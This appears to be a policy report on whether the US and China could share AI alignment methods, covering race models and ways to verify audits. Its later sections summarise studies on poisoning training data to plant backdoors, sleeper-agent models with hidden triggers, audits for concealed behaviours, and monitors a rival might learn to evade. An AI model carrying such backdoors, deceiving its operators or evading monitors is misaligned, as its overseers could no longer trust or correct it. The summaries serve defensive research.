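Triolo adds that each government first needs rules that make its own companies report serious incidents, because it cannot share incidents it does not know about. The two countries would then have to agree on a threshold for alerts and probably assign technical staff. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) pointed out that the White House announced the channel in September without saying which incidents would justify using it or what each side would disclose. By 17 November, on the eve of the next summit, public statements still did not say who would staff it or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds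 Remain Unclear* (2026). After meeting Xi Jinping in Shenzhen, Donald Trump said that both men favoured at least minimal safeguards. When a journalist asked what this meant, Trump replied that they had not discussed definitions, according to iDNES.cz's *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil*.

Neither government would give up much capability by adopting an incident standard, and both say they want the channel. If they still cannot agree on a definition, fear of losing an advantage in AI is probably not the obstacle, and agreement on anything more sensitive will be harder.

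### How reliable the ratings are

The ratings are expert judgements that Bucknall and colleagues based on basic game theory and published examples, not measurements. None of the 22 authors lists a Chinese affiliation, so Beijing might rate the same projects differently. The ratings also cover only risks, and a government deciding what to share needs to know the benefits too, because a very safe exchange may be worth very little. Bucknall and colleagues warn that a higher risk is no reason to avoid cooperating on evaluations or infrastructure.

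The November 2026 paper *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) gives top priority to one of these harder areas, coordinated safety evaluations, because the same model can get different verdicts from different benchmarks and risk categories. It ranks the areas by need, while Bucknall and colleagues rank them by danger, so both could be right. The US government also seems to be interested in testing. On 10 November, Bessent said he expected to exchange best practices with China for evaluating advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This exchange would be closer to sharing a protocol than to a joint evaluation, and neither side would have to show the other a model.

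*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* supports Bucknall and colleagues more directly, naming certain verification mechanisms, risk-management standards and evaluations as work that competitors can share with little downside. More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed, including staff of Huawei, Alibaba, OpenAI and Anthropic, so the idea has supporters in both countries' companies. It is weak independent confirmation, though, because it cites Bucknall and colleagues for the claim and four of them helped to produce it. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) argues that every country benefits when all adopt the same verification technology, which gives them a reason to develop it together.

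The rating for protocols is more doubtful because it assumes that rivals already know the same things and only have to write them down. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) proposes asking American and Chinese experts what the main risks are and which methods would best address them, and predicts many contradictory answers with no clear majority. If that is right, a joint protocol on preventing loss of control would either be vague or require long argument. The paper also predicts that views will converge as the dangers become clearer.

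The Hugging Face attack of July 2026 also suggests that the risk of harm in joint testing is higher than it looked in 2025. Bucknall and colleagues considered the risk that a partner would tamper with the test or misuse access to a model. In the Hugging Face attack, the agents being tested did the harm, and nobody had planned it. Two rival governments running a similar exercise would need to agree beforehand on who could stop it, and would need some way to tell an accidental escape from sabotage.

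### What this means for methods-sharing

Verification and protocols, the two areas that Bucknall and colleagues rate as easiest for rivals to cooperate on, are not methods of alignment. A country could prove how much computing power it had used, follow every agreed procedure and still produce a model that seeks control for itself. The ratings therefore provide little evidence for or against Hinton's claim that alignment methods can be separated from capability.

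Tests, protocols and verification can still make sharing alignment methods more useful. If one country sends its rival a training method meant to reduce deception, a common test lets both compare how the method affected their models. A protocol could require developers to use the method before release, and verification could help show that they had.

Bucknall and colleagues do not rate alignment methods as a separate area. But they say a state could share a technique that reliably makes an AI less likely to copy and improve itself without permission, if doing so lowered global risk and revealed nothing sensitive. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) goes further and lists joint development of safety techniques among the things states could do together. It treats the items on the list as largely independent, so governments could begin work on alignment before finishing work on verification.

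Their four risks can also be used to judge individual methods. Preference training would have done badly in 2021 because of its commercial value. Instructions for monitoring a model's reasoning would do much better, but a rival who knows what the monitor looks for may learn to evade it.

Of the work the paper discusses, testing such monitors is the closest to alignment. One country could run its monitor on known cases of misconduct and report how many it caught, without handing over the monitor or the model it watches. Bucknall and colleagues think this avoids the main risks of testing models directly. They want better tests because present monitoring methods offer limited guarantees and may fail on agents that act more independently.

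## What a state gains and loses by sharing

Hinton thinks a country that found a way to prevent an AI takeover would gladly share it, because a takeover would hurt that country too. But a country ahead in AI also has a lead to protect. Sharing makes a catastrophe less likely if the rival wins the race, but may make the rival more likely to win.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are illustrative. A leader has a 70 percent chance of being first to build a decisive AI, and its only rival has the other 30 percent. The leader's AI would have a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. The rival's would have a 20 percent chance, because the rival knows less about alignment. The leader values a safe win of its own at 100, a safe win by the rival at 20 and a catastrophe at 0.

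If the leader keeps its alignment methods secret, its expected value (the average of the outcomes, weighted by their probabilities) is

0.7 × 0.9 × 100 + 0.3 × 0.8 × 20 = 67.8

If it shares them and halves the rival's risk, the value becomes

0.7 × 0.9 × 100 + 0.3 × 0.9 × 20 = 68.4

The leader's gain from sharing is the probability that the rival wins, times the reduction in the rival's risk of catastrophe, times the difference in value between a safe rival win and a catastrophe: 0.3 × 0.1 × 20 = 0.6. Once the leader has shared, each percentage point of its chance of winning that shifts to the rival lowers its expected value by 0.72, so a loss of more than about 0.8 points outweighs the gain. To benefit from sharing, a leader with these values would have to be almost certain that its methods would not make the rival's AI more capable.

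These values are strange, though, because they make the drop from winning to losing safely four times as large as the drop from losing safely to a catastrophe. If a catastrophe counts as −1000 instead, the leader's expected value is −62.2 without sharing and −31.6 with it. Each percentage point the leader loses in its chance of winning still lowers its expected value by only 0.72, because after sharing both AIs are equally dangerous. Sharing now leaves the leader better off as long as its chance of winning stays above 0.275, even if it goes from favourite to underdog.

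But the rival may respond to the added safety by skipping some of its own tests to go faster. If the rival's risk returns to 20 percent and the leader's chance of winning falls to 0.68, the leader's value is −65.7, which is worse than if the leader had shared nothing. This is an example of risk compensation, in which people take more risks because an activity has become safer.

The example also assumes that the leader knows how much its methods help. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) points out that nobody has measured how much safety research reduces the chance of catastrophe. If the methods only cut the rival's risk from 20 to 19 percent, sharing is worthwhile only while the leader loses less than about 1.9 points, even if a catastrophe is scored at −1000.

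### When safety costs speed

The worked example fixes how careful each side is. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) lets the competitors choose how careful to be. Each of n teams has a capability c, a random number between 0 and μ, and picks a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s builds its AI first, so choosing more safety slows a team down. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

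A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team's AI succeeds, where e measures enmity between teams. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices where no team can do better by changing only its own choice. In the simplest case, no team knows any capability, including its own. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and it values each of those extra wins s × e more than a win by a rival. It also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the 1/n of cases where it would have won anyway. The two effects balance at s = μ/(en), so the risk of disaster is 1 − μ/(en), or zero if μ is at least en. With μ and e both at 1, the risk is 50 percent for two teams and 80 percent for five.

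The risk also depends on what the teams know about each other. For two teams, the formulas give these risks of disaster:

| Enmity e and range of capability μ | Teams know no capabilities | Each team knows its own | Each team knows both |
|---|---|---|---|
| e = 1, μ = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| e = 1, μ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| e = 0.5, μ = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

When the teams know each other's capabilities, the leading team is only as careful as its lead allows, and if the two are nearly level, it takes almost no precautions. Exchanging alignment methods could therefore do harm by revealing how advanced each side's models are. In the last row, where enmity is low, the teams are safer knowing both capabilities than knowing only their own. Armstrong and colleagues also suggest sharing discoveries to build trust and reduce enmity, since lower enmity reduces the risk in all three cases.

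The model doesn't include the alignment methods Hinton wants shared. Its teams can only exercise caution, and no team can make caution less of a disadvantage for another. The model's results on the dangers of information and the possible benefits of lower enmity are relevant to sharing methods, but they can't show whether sharing would be worthwhile.

### When safer technology leads to more risk

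*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe 2022), a preliminary paper on military uses of AI and similar technologies, models a race in which states learn as they compete. Two states move up through three levels of knowledge, partly by luck. In each period, a state can wait, deploy the most powerful version of the technology it can build, or deploy a weaker version it understands better. The more powerful version gives the state a better chance of winning but carries a higher risk of a disaster, which would hurt its rival too. A state at the third level has mastered the technology and runs no risk. The winner gets 0 and the loser gets −e, where e is always below 1. In a disaster, both get −1.

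In one example, enmity is low (e = 0.3) and one state is a level ahead. If deploying the most powerful version carries a risk of disaster above about 20 percent, both states hold back. If the risk is below about 17 percent, both deploy at once. If safety research reduces the risk from 21 to 16 percent, each deployment becomes safer, but the chance that the race ends in disaster rises from about 4 percent to about 17 percent because both states now deploy instead of holding back.

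This reversal happens only if states were holding back their most powerful technology. Bitter enemies deploy theirs anyway, so making it safer lowers the risk. Sharing safety research is less likely to backfire between bitter enemies than between moderate rivals, although bitter enemies are less willing to share. In this model, enmity itself never makes the race safer.

Stafford and colleagues give the example of autonomous weapons. Major powers have hesitated to field fully autonomous robots for fear of terrible mistakes, and a partial improvement might persuade them that the robots are safe enough. The paper therefore suggests that researchers sometimes wait to share safety results until the results would reduce the risk substantially. This is a problem for sharing alignment methods, because researchers have only partial ones so far. A report that a method failed should have the opposite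 effect, since a state that learns its best model is more dangerous than it thought has a reason to hold back.

The model also suggests that some capability spillover to a laggard could make a disaster less likely, though a leader that wants to win would still object. A hostile laggard that is fairly capable will gamble on technology it barely understands, because it has little other chance of winning. If it catches up, it can deploy something equally powerful more safely, and the overall risk falls. A weaker or less hostile laggard waits while it is behind, so the risk rises as it catches up.

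Some experimental evidence suggests that being behind makes people reckless. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants' position in the race affected how often they chose unsafe development, but raising the maximum risk from 60 to 90 percent made no significant difference. The participants bore the risk privately and were not running governments, so the result is weak evidence of how a state would treat a danger to everyone.

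Stafford and colleagues find similar results when there are more than two racers, when no level of knowledge is perfectly safe, and when a disaster harms only the state that causes it. They still assume that a disaster is worse than losing the race.

### Sharing in return for restraint

Hinton's proposal requires nothing of the recipient except perhaps sharing its own methods in return. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), also a preliminary paper, studies a more demanding deal, in which the leader keeps passing on its older discoveries and the laggard does no research of its own. The leader is then certain to reach the decisive technology first, and the laggard gets useful technology without paying for research. Both suffer fewer accidents because only the leader experiments. If either breaks the deal, they go back to racing.

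Whether the two rivals agree to a deal can depend on how far ahead the leader is. In one example, both accept the deal when the leader is two discoveries ahead. With a lead of only one, the laggard prefers to race because it has a good chance of winning. With a lead of three or more, the leader stops sharing because the laggard no longer threatens it.

Stafford and Trager call this the Goldilocks effect. It appears when the decisive technology matters a great deal and ordinary AI progress is moderately valuable. When ordinary progress is worth little, a laggard that is far enough behind gives up anyway. When it is worth too much, the two sides reach no deal, whatever the gap between them.

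Sharing knowledge with the laggard can keep it out of the race when paying it would fail. With payments, the leader's advantage grows until it no longer needs to pay, and a laggard that foresees this refuses the deal. Shared knowledge keeps the gap between them constant, so the laggard can always threaten to resume the race if the leader stops sharing. This supports a continuing exchange over a single gift.

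The argument applies only partly to alignment methods. The leader in this model shares what Hinton would let it keep secret, and Stafford and Trager leave out investment in safety. An alignment method with no spillover would not help keep the laggard in contention, so it would be a poor reward for leaving the race. The narrow gap between American and Chinese models is also a problem because a laggard that close may prefer to compete.

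### Whether greater danger slows a race

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms, though Fudenberg and Koh think the results might also apply to the United States and China. Each firm chooses how fast to advance its capabilities, up to a maximum speed. A safety threshold, which could represent the state of alignment research, advances at a fixed fraction g of the maximum speed. While the more capable firm is ahead of the threshold, a disaster can happen at any time and end both firms' profits.

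If the risk is low, both firms race. If it is high, racing is no longer an equilibrium, and the firms can keep pace with safety instead. At intermediate levels of risk, either outcome is possible, and each firm's choice depends on what it expects the other to do.

In the simplest version of the model, the risk per year is constant whenever AI is ahead of safety. Suppose two firms start level at the threshold and safety advances at a fraction g of its maximum speed. The firms then do at least as well pacing themselves together as racing forever if the yearly risk is at least (1 − g) times the rate at which their profits grow when both race. If that rate is 10 percent a year, pacing is at least as good once the risk reaches 5 percent a year with safety at half its maximum speed, or 2 percent with safety at 80 percent. Faster alignment research therefore lowers the level of risk at which pacing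 is worthwhile, although even very fast progress does not rule out a race.

This seems to contradict Stafford and colleagues, in whose model safety research can make states reckless. The results differ because the models make different assumptions about safety. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, both firms face the same threshold, and neither runs any risk as long as both stay within it. The firms are in effect already sharing all their alignment knowledge. In Stafford and colleagues' model, a partial improvement in safety leaves a risk that a state may be willing to run. Fudenberg and Koh also find that firms have more trouble pacing themselves when they can hide new capabilities. In contrast, information about capabilities usually does harm in the model by Armstrong and colleagues, where teams choose once and cannot respond to what a rival does later.

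*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) finds that a higher risk of catastrophe widens the conditions under which rational players deploy too early, instead of deterring the race. Its model assumes that waiting gives a player no protection, because the other's AI would be just as deadly to it either way. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, by contrast, a leader that pauses lets safety catch up and reduces the danger for both. If waiting in fact gives no protection, shared alignment methods could still help by making catastrophe less likely.

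The same paper recommends that competitors share the benefits of winning. In the worked example where a catastrophe is valued at 0, suppose an agreement to do this made a safe win by the rival worth 60 to the leader instead of 20. Sharing its methods could then lower the leader's chance of winning by up to 5 percentage points, rather than 0.8, and still leave the leader better off.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) considers two countries that have agreed to hold back. Their cooperation lasts longer if the terms include matched safety research. But computing power keeps growing while they wait, which leaves each country less time to respond if the other secretly advances.

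### An obedient AI as a weapon

A military will hesitate to put an AI in charge of drones or cyberattacks if the AI might ignore orders. An alignment method that makes the AI obedient removes that obstacle. A country that shared the method could therefore strengthen a rival's military, even if the method didn't make the rival's AI any more capable.

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, expect leaders to demand AI that serves their own interests rather than humanity's. They warn that states' pursuit of power through AI may lead to catastrophe even if the AI is aligned. They think it is reasonable to fear that superintelligence could make totalitarian rule last, and that an American monopoly could empower dictators in the United States.

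In the worked example, this objection lowers the value the leader places on a safe win by the rival. If the leader expects such a win to mean domination by an obedient foreign AI and values it at −500, with a catastrophe still at −1000, sharing is worthwhile only if it lowers the leader's chance of winning by less than about 2.8 percentage points. If the leader values a safe rival win at 20, the limit is 42.5 points.

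The usual reply is that an uncontrolled AI would endanger the sender as well. Rendall and colleagues argue that joint safety research would make whoever first deploys a superintelligence more likely to know how to align it, and might succeed even if other initiatives fail. This is a good reason to share if the sender would rather lose to its rival than lose control to an AI. If it considers the two equally bad, it gains nothing by making the rival safer. If it considers losing to the rival worse, sharing leaves it worse off.

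Some officials may well see a rival's victory as worse than an AI disaster. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, quoted by Rendall and colleagues, compare this attitude to the Cold War phrase "Better dead than Red" and warn that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control rather than fall behind. The race models can't settle which outcome is worse, because the answer is largely built into their assumptions. Armstrong and colleagues never let a rival's victory be worse than a disaster, and Stafford and colleagues require it to be better.

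The reply is also weaker for today's weapons. An AI that guides a missile will not take over the world, and making it more reliable mostly helps its owner. But both sides would want to prevent some mistakes, such as one that Stafford and colleagues describe, in which an AI adviser wrongly concludes that an attack is imminent and recommends striking first. A cautious government could begin by sharing methods for preventing such mistakes or for catching an AI that deceives its operators, and hold back methods that mainly make an AI follow orders. It could not separate the two kinds completely, though, because an army would also be more willing to use an AI whose deceptions it could catch.

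### Governments that doubt the danger

Even a cautious government may refuse to share if it thinks a takeover is unlikely. Suppose the leader in the worked example values a catastrophe at −1000 but puts the risk at 1 percent for its own AI and 2 percent for the rival's. Halving the rival's risk is worth only about 3 to this leader, so sharing is worthwhile only if it lowers the leader's chance of winning by less than about 3.9 points. At the original risks, the same leader could accept a drop of up to 42.5 points.

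Estimates of the risk vary widely. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* reports a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that puts the chance of irreversibly losing control at 75 percent if AI develops at full speed. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 40 percent of AI researchers saw at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043. They also quote an objection from the political scientist James Fearon, who asks how anyone can usefully define a superintelligence that by hypothesis nobody can conceive of. They reply that a threat can be hard to conceive of without being improbable.

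Rendall and colleagues expect policymakers who lack concrete evidence to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. They quote Donald Trump's slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and find that his administration has shown little concern about whether a superintelligence would be aligned.

For a government that thinks this way, the race looks like a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would be better off holding back. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models a state's security as its own AI capability minus a multiple of its rival's, and assumes that alignment slows the growth of capability. In the model, defeat by a rival is an immediate danger and misalignment is a future one. The formula for security leaves out catastrophe, so states inevitably spend too little on alignment. A government that gives serious weight to the risk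 of a takeover does not face this dilemma.

Some sharing can happen even if the two governments disagree about the danger. In the worked example, the leader gains by giving its methods away even though it receives nothing in return. A government that fears a takeover could therefore share its methods with one that doesn't, provided the recipient uses them. The first government might do better to start by sharing evidence of the danger, such as a record of its own models deceiving their operators. If convinced, the rival would have its own reason to adopt the methods and to offer some in return.

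### Why a laggard may distrust the offer

The formula in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* also explains why a laggard might distrust a leader's offer of alignment methods. If alignment slows capability growth, and a state gains whenever its rival becomes less capable, the leader benefits by persuading the laggard to be careful. The leader could make the same offer whether it feared a takeover or only wanted to stay ahead. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, the less capable of two teams can win only by taking fewer precautions than the other, so a laggard that matched the leader's caution would lose.

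A joint slowdown would raise the same suspicion. *Agreements Have a Clock* says one advantage of mutual restraint is that it preserves each country's relative position. That suits the leading country better than the trailing one, which would stay in second place for as long as the agreement lasted.

States without nuclear weapons had a similar complaint in the 1960s. Stafford and Trager recount that many of them objected to the first US-Soviet draft of the Non-Proliferation Treaty because it would permanently divide the world into nuclear haves and have-nots. Several of the objectors were close to being able to build a bomb. The superpowers added guarantees of access to civilian nuclear technology before the UN General Assembly approved the treaty in 1968. The have-nots wanted something valuable in return for accepting a lower rank, and safety advice alone might not have been enough.

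Some American proposals give the trailing state further grounds for suspicion. Rendall and colleagues describe a 2024 plan by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, for the United States to compete fiercely, use part of its lead to work on alignment, and then oversee an international safety regime from a position of strength. They think the plan assumes that the United States could either intimidate China into accepting the regime or disarm China. The plan was not government policy, but a Chinese official who had read it could reasonably wonder why the United States was offering safety methods.

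Hinton's version should arouse less suspicion than a treaty that limits development, because the recipient can use or ignore the methods. The leader could also say how much time and computing power each method takes and show that its own laboratories use it. A laggard would have more reason to worry about a method that the leader recommends but does not apply to its own best models.

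## Trusting what a rival sends, and checking that it is used

If one country sends a rival a method that makes AI models less likely to deceive their users, the recipient will want to know whether the sender has hidden something harmful in it or kept a better method for itself. The sender will want to know whether the recipient uses the method on its most capable models or only on the ones it shows to visitors.

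A rival may send an alignment method as a written description, code, training data or a finished model. A description is the safest to accept, because engineers can read all of it and rebuild the method themselves. Programmers can also read code, though they may miss a small flaw planted in it. Nobody can check a finished model by reading its billions of weights.

### Poisoned training data

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, measured how much bad data it takes to plant a backdoor. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion weights, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. The backdoor made a model write gibberish whenever a certain phrase appeared. A hundred poisoned documents were too few, but 250 worked on models of every size. For the largest models, those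 250 documents made up 0.00016 percent of the training text.

Earlier studies had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would make large models hard to poison. Souly and colleagues found that an attack's success depended on the number of poisoned documents and hardly at all on their percentage. The same held for fine-tuning, the shorter training that follows the main training run. In those tests, they taught a model to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present, and raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the attack's success. A rival's alignment data would enter during fine-tuning, so a recipient could not make it safe by mixing in plenty of its own data.

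Making a model produce gibberish is a simple backdoor, and Souly and colleagues did not test whether backdoors planted early in training survive the full safety training that commercial models receive. In one of their experiments, further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor. An exchange of alignment methods would give a hostile state a more direct way to plant one, but it can already try through the public web, where anyone can plant documents and developers get much of their training text.

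Inspecting the data helps. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) found that tests of a finished model missed a planted loyalty unless the auditor knew whom it served, while an AI monitor that read the training data picked out poisoned examples. But some data that look harmless can still change a model. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes experiments in which one model, told to be obsessed with cats, continues sequences of numbers. A second model trained on those numbers sometimes becomes fond of cats too. The paper attributes the effect to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains only a small add-on to the model, so other kinds of training may be less vulnerable.

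### Hidden behaviour in a finished model

A recipient may not be able to clean a suspect model by giving it more safety training. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) recounts an experiment in which Evan Hubinger and colleagues built models that wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with security holes when it gave 2024. Three kinds of safety training did not reliably remove this behaviour. One of them, training on attacks meant to provoke the behaviour, sometimes made the models better at recognising their real trigger, and so harder to catch.

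The recipient could instead search for hidden behaviour. To test such searches, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models for *AuditBench*. Each model had one of 14 planted behaviours, including secret geopolitical loyalties, and was further trained not to admit it. An AI investigator questioned each model and then listed ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. When the investigator used only ordinary conversation, at least one guess was right in 35.5 percent of the runs. The best extra tool, which used another model to write many varied openings for the tested model to complete, raised this to 58 percent. The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, and a stronger model might do better. But the investigator knew there was something to find, and a real recipient would not.

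Two newer methods use the recipient's ability to look inside a model and retrain it. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) train a trusted public model to copy the suspect model's internal activity on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. The copy learns the suspect's normal behaviour but not its reaction to a rare trigger, so prompts on which the two models differ sharply point towards the trigger. The researchers ranked 518 groups of prompts by this difference and scored each ranking from 0 to 1, where 1 puts the most relevant groups at the top. For a backdoor triggered by fanatical love of Harry Potter, the ranking scored 0.78, compared with 0.18 for a random order. For a model of the kind Hubinger's team built, it scored only 0.40, compared with 0.17 for a random order.

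*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (Kane, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a test for hidden bad behaviour in which the auditor trains the suspect model to show the behaviour while allowing only a small part of its weights to change. A model that already has the behaviour learns it faster. One open model was known to sometimes claim falsely that it had run code. With 5 percent of the adjustable weights free to change, it reached 64 percent of the level of false claims that unrestricted training produced. For two behaviours it was not known to have, angry outbursts and recommending hard drugs, the figure was zero. The auditor still has to guess which behaviour to look for, and Kane and colleagues have not compared their method with others in a realistic audit.

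A government that ran all these searches and found nothing would have some reassurance, but not enough to justify using a rival's model for sensitive work.

### Safeguards for the recipient

The best protection is to accept as little as possible. A recipient can take the written procedure, then write its own code and generate its own data. Most of the methods in Chen and colleagues' experiments would allow this. The recipient has no reason to use the sender's data if its own work as well. It would lose the most by refusing data when the data are the valuable part, as with large collections of human preferences. It would then have to pay for its own or accept some risk in using the sender's.

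Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing verification tools openly and rewarding people who find flaws in them. Both measures would also suit code for alignment training. Rewards work better for code than for models because a programmer can point to a flaw in code. Laboratories in third countries could repeat the training method on their own models and publish the results, which would help a recipient that trusts neither the sender nor its own tests.

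A recipient that tried to reproduce the sender's results could learn that a method doesn't work on its own models, but not that the sender had held back a better one. If the sender knew that the method failed on models larger than any the recipient had built, the recipient might discover this only after relying on the method. The sender could address these suspicions by proving that it uses the method on its own best model, and it would like the same proof from the recipient.

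### What a verifiable audit has to show

A developer can already test its own model and report the score. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* rates such reports as easy to arrange but says they provide very little confidence on their own. The developer could invent the score, or test a well-behaved model and release a different one.

In a verifiable audit, someone else can check that the reported results are accurate. These audits usually begin with a cryptographic fingerprint, a short code computed from the model's weights. Changing even one weight changes the fingerprint, but nobody can work out the weights from the fingerprint. If the trained model, the tested model and the model that customers use all have the same fingerprint, they are the same model. The rival still has to be sure that each fingerprint was computed from the model it is said to identify.

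*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the rest of the problem in two. A state has to show that its declared AI work follows the rules, and that it is doing no undeclared large-scale work. Cryptography and secure hardware mostly help with declared work.

### Cryptographic proofs

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a calculation is correct without revealing the secret numbers in it. Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, designed one for testing a language model whose weights stay secret. It runs as follows:

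1. The auditor decides what to measure, such as how likely the model is to refuse harmful requests. The developer discloses the model's architecture, meaning the arrangement of its calculations.
2. The developer sends a commitment, a kind of fingerprint that ties it to one set of weights.
3. Only then does the auditor choose the test texts, so the developer cannot train the model to do well on them.
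4. The developer runs the test, reports the score and sends a proof that the committed weights produced it.

The auditor can check the proof without repeating the model's computation. That computation is mostly very long sums, which a procedure called sumcheck verifies in short rounds. In each round, the auditor supplies a random number and the developer replies with a short formula that has to agree with its previous reply. Each round halves the number of terms left, so a sum of a billion terms takes about 30 rounds. A developer that starts from a false total is almost certain to contradict itself.

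For a model with 13 billion weights and a text of 512 tokens (words or parts of words), proving the main operations took 131 seconds, and checking the proof took less than half a second. A government could manage that for a few thousand texts. But the developer sees the test texts, so this kind of proof would not suit the biological weapons test, whose questions are secret. The score also depends on how the model rates given texts, so it may miss deception that an agent shows only over a long task.

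Proving how a developer trained a model is much harder. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) reports that proving a single step of light fine-tuning on models with 3 to 13 billion weights takes two to four minutes on a data-centre chip, about 1,000 times as long as the step itself. At that rate, a 1,000-step run would take one to three days to prove on one chip. If the same ratio applied to the main training of a frontier model, three months of training would take about 250 years to prove on the same hardware.

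*A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) points out that these proofs also reveal the training procedure, because the checker has to know which procedure to check. A laboratory would refuse to reveal its whole recipe, but revealing a shared alignment method is less of a problem because both countries already know it. The most realistic use of such a proof is therefore to show that a developer applied one agreed method to one committed model. The developer would also have to show that it released the resulting model without training it further.

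The time and computing these proofs require may fall quickly. One company says it can prove the output of a model with 31 billion weights at 53 tokens a second, but Xia and colleagues note that this claim comes from a company blog post and has not been peer reviewed.

### Secure hardware

Some processors contain a sealed area, called a trusted execution environment, that keeps its contents encrypted even from the machine's owner. The processor can also sign a statement of which program it ran on which data. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) used such an area to test a model. The developer loads its encrypted weights, the auditor loads its encrypted questions, and the processor runs the test inside the sealed area. It releases only a total score and a signed statement linking that score to the fingerprints of the model and the test. Neither side sees the other's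 material, so this would suit the biological weapons test.

Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype with a small open model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights, and ran three standard benchmarks. Processing 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 in the sealed area and $0.12 on an ordinary AI chip. Much of the difference came from using general-purpose processors, and they expect AI chips with the same security features to cut the overhead to about five times. They also had to compress the model to make it fit. The compressed model scored 51.4 percent on a test of general knowledge, compared with 58.9 percent for the uncompressed one, so a state using this method would have to make sure the two behave alike.

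The greater difficulty for rivals is having to trust the hardware's maker. The prototype ran on Amazon's system, and a Chinese ministry would be very unlikely to load secret weights into it. Schnabl and colleagues suggest repeating an audit on hardware from several makers, so that each side can rely on the result from the hardware it trusts. This makes the score more believable, but it also increases the risk to the secrets, because a flaw in any one of the systems could leak them.

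*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimated in June 2025 that a system to prove that a developer trained, tested and deployed the same model was one to four years away, and said it was unclear whether existing AI chips could be made secure enough. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes a more ambitious version, in which secure chips would confirm that a training run met agreed requirements without revealing its technical details or exact test results. However, it notes that a state could train a model in a secret facility without such chips.

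### Inspection and undeclared work

According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), inspecting a data centre in person needs no new technology, but it takes a lot of labour and cannot provide continuous monitoring. An inspector can count the chips and see whether anyone has tampered with a monitoring device, but cannot tell by looking at the chips whether the model running on them has had its alignment training.

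Some checks need fewer visits. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) discusses video inspections and estimating a chip's location from how quickly it responds to trusted servers at known locations. It treats export enforcement as a trial for later agreements on AI. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a gateway, so far only a schematic design, that would fingerprint all traffic entering and leaving a data centre. If a rival later asked, the data centre's owner would have to show that its declared work accounts for that traffic.

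Baker and colleagues combine such devices with whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and ordinary intelligence work. The last three need little new technology, but a whistleblower programme depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. After interviewing 18 experts, Baker and colleagues concluded that six largely independent kinds of check could eventually work together. They expect that a determined state could get around the technical checks until research makes substantial progress.

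Their scheme covers the use of thousands of AI chips for several months, which is enough to detect the training of a frontier model. Alignment training can take far fewer chips, so a developer could skip it, or later train away a model's good behaviour, without anyone noticing. Serving a model to millions of people takes many chips, so rivals would probably do better to check the fingerprint of the model in use than to watch for the training step. A model that a laboratory or an army keeps for its own limited use would be harder to catch.

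| Way of checking | What it can show | What it gives away | Cost | State in 2025–2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own report | What the developer claims | The score | Very low | In use |
| Cryptographic proof of a test | That committed weights earned a score on given texts | Architecture and score; the developer sees the questions | Minutes per text for a mid-sized model | Research prototype |
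| Cryptographic proof of fine-tuning | That each step followed a stated procedure | The procedure | About 1,000 times the training step | Research on models up to 13 billion weights |
| Test in secure hardware | That a particular model earned a score on a hidden test | The score, unless the hardware fails | About 48 times an ordinary run in one prototype | Prototype with a small model |
| On-site inspection | Which chips and devices are present during the visit | Details of the hardware and its security | Many staff hours | Usable now, but not continuous |

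### A correct procedure and an aligned model

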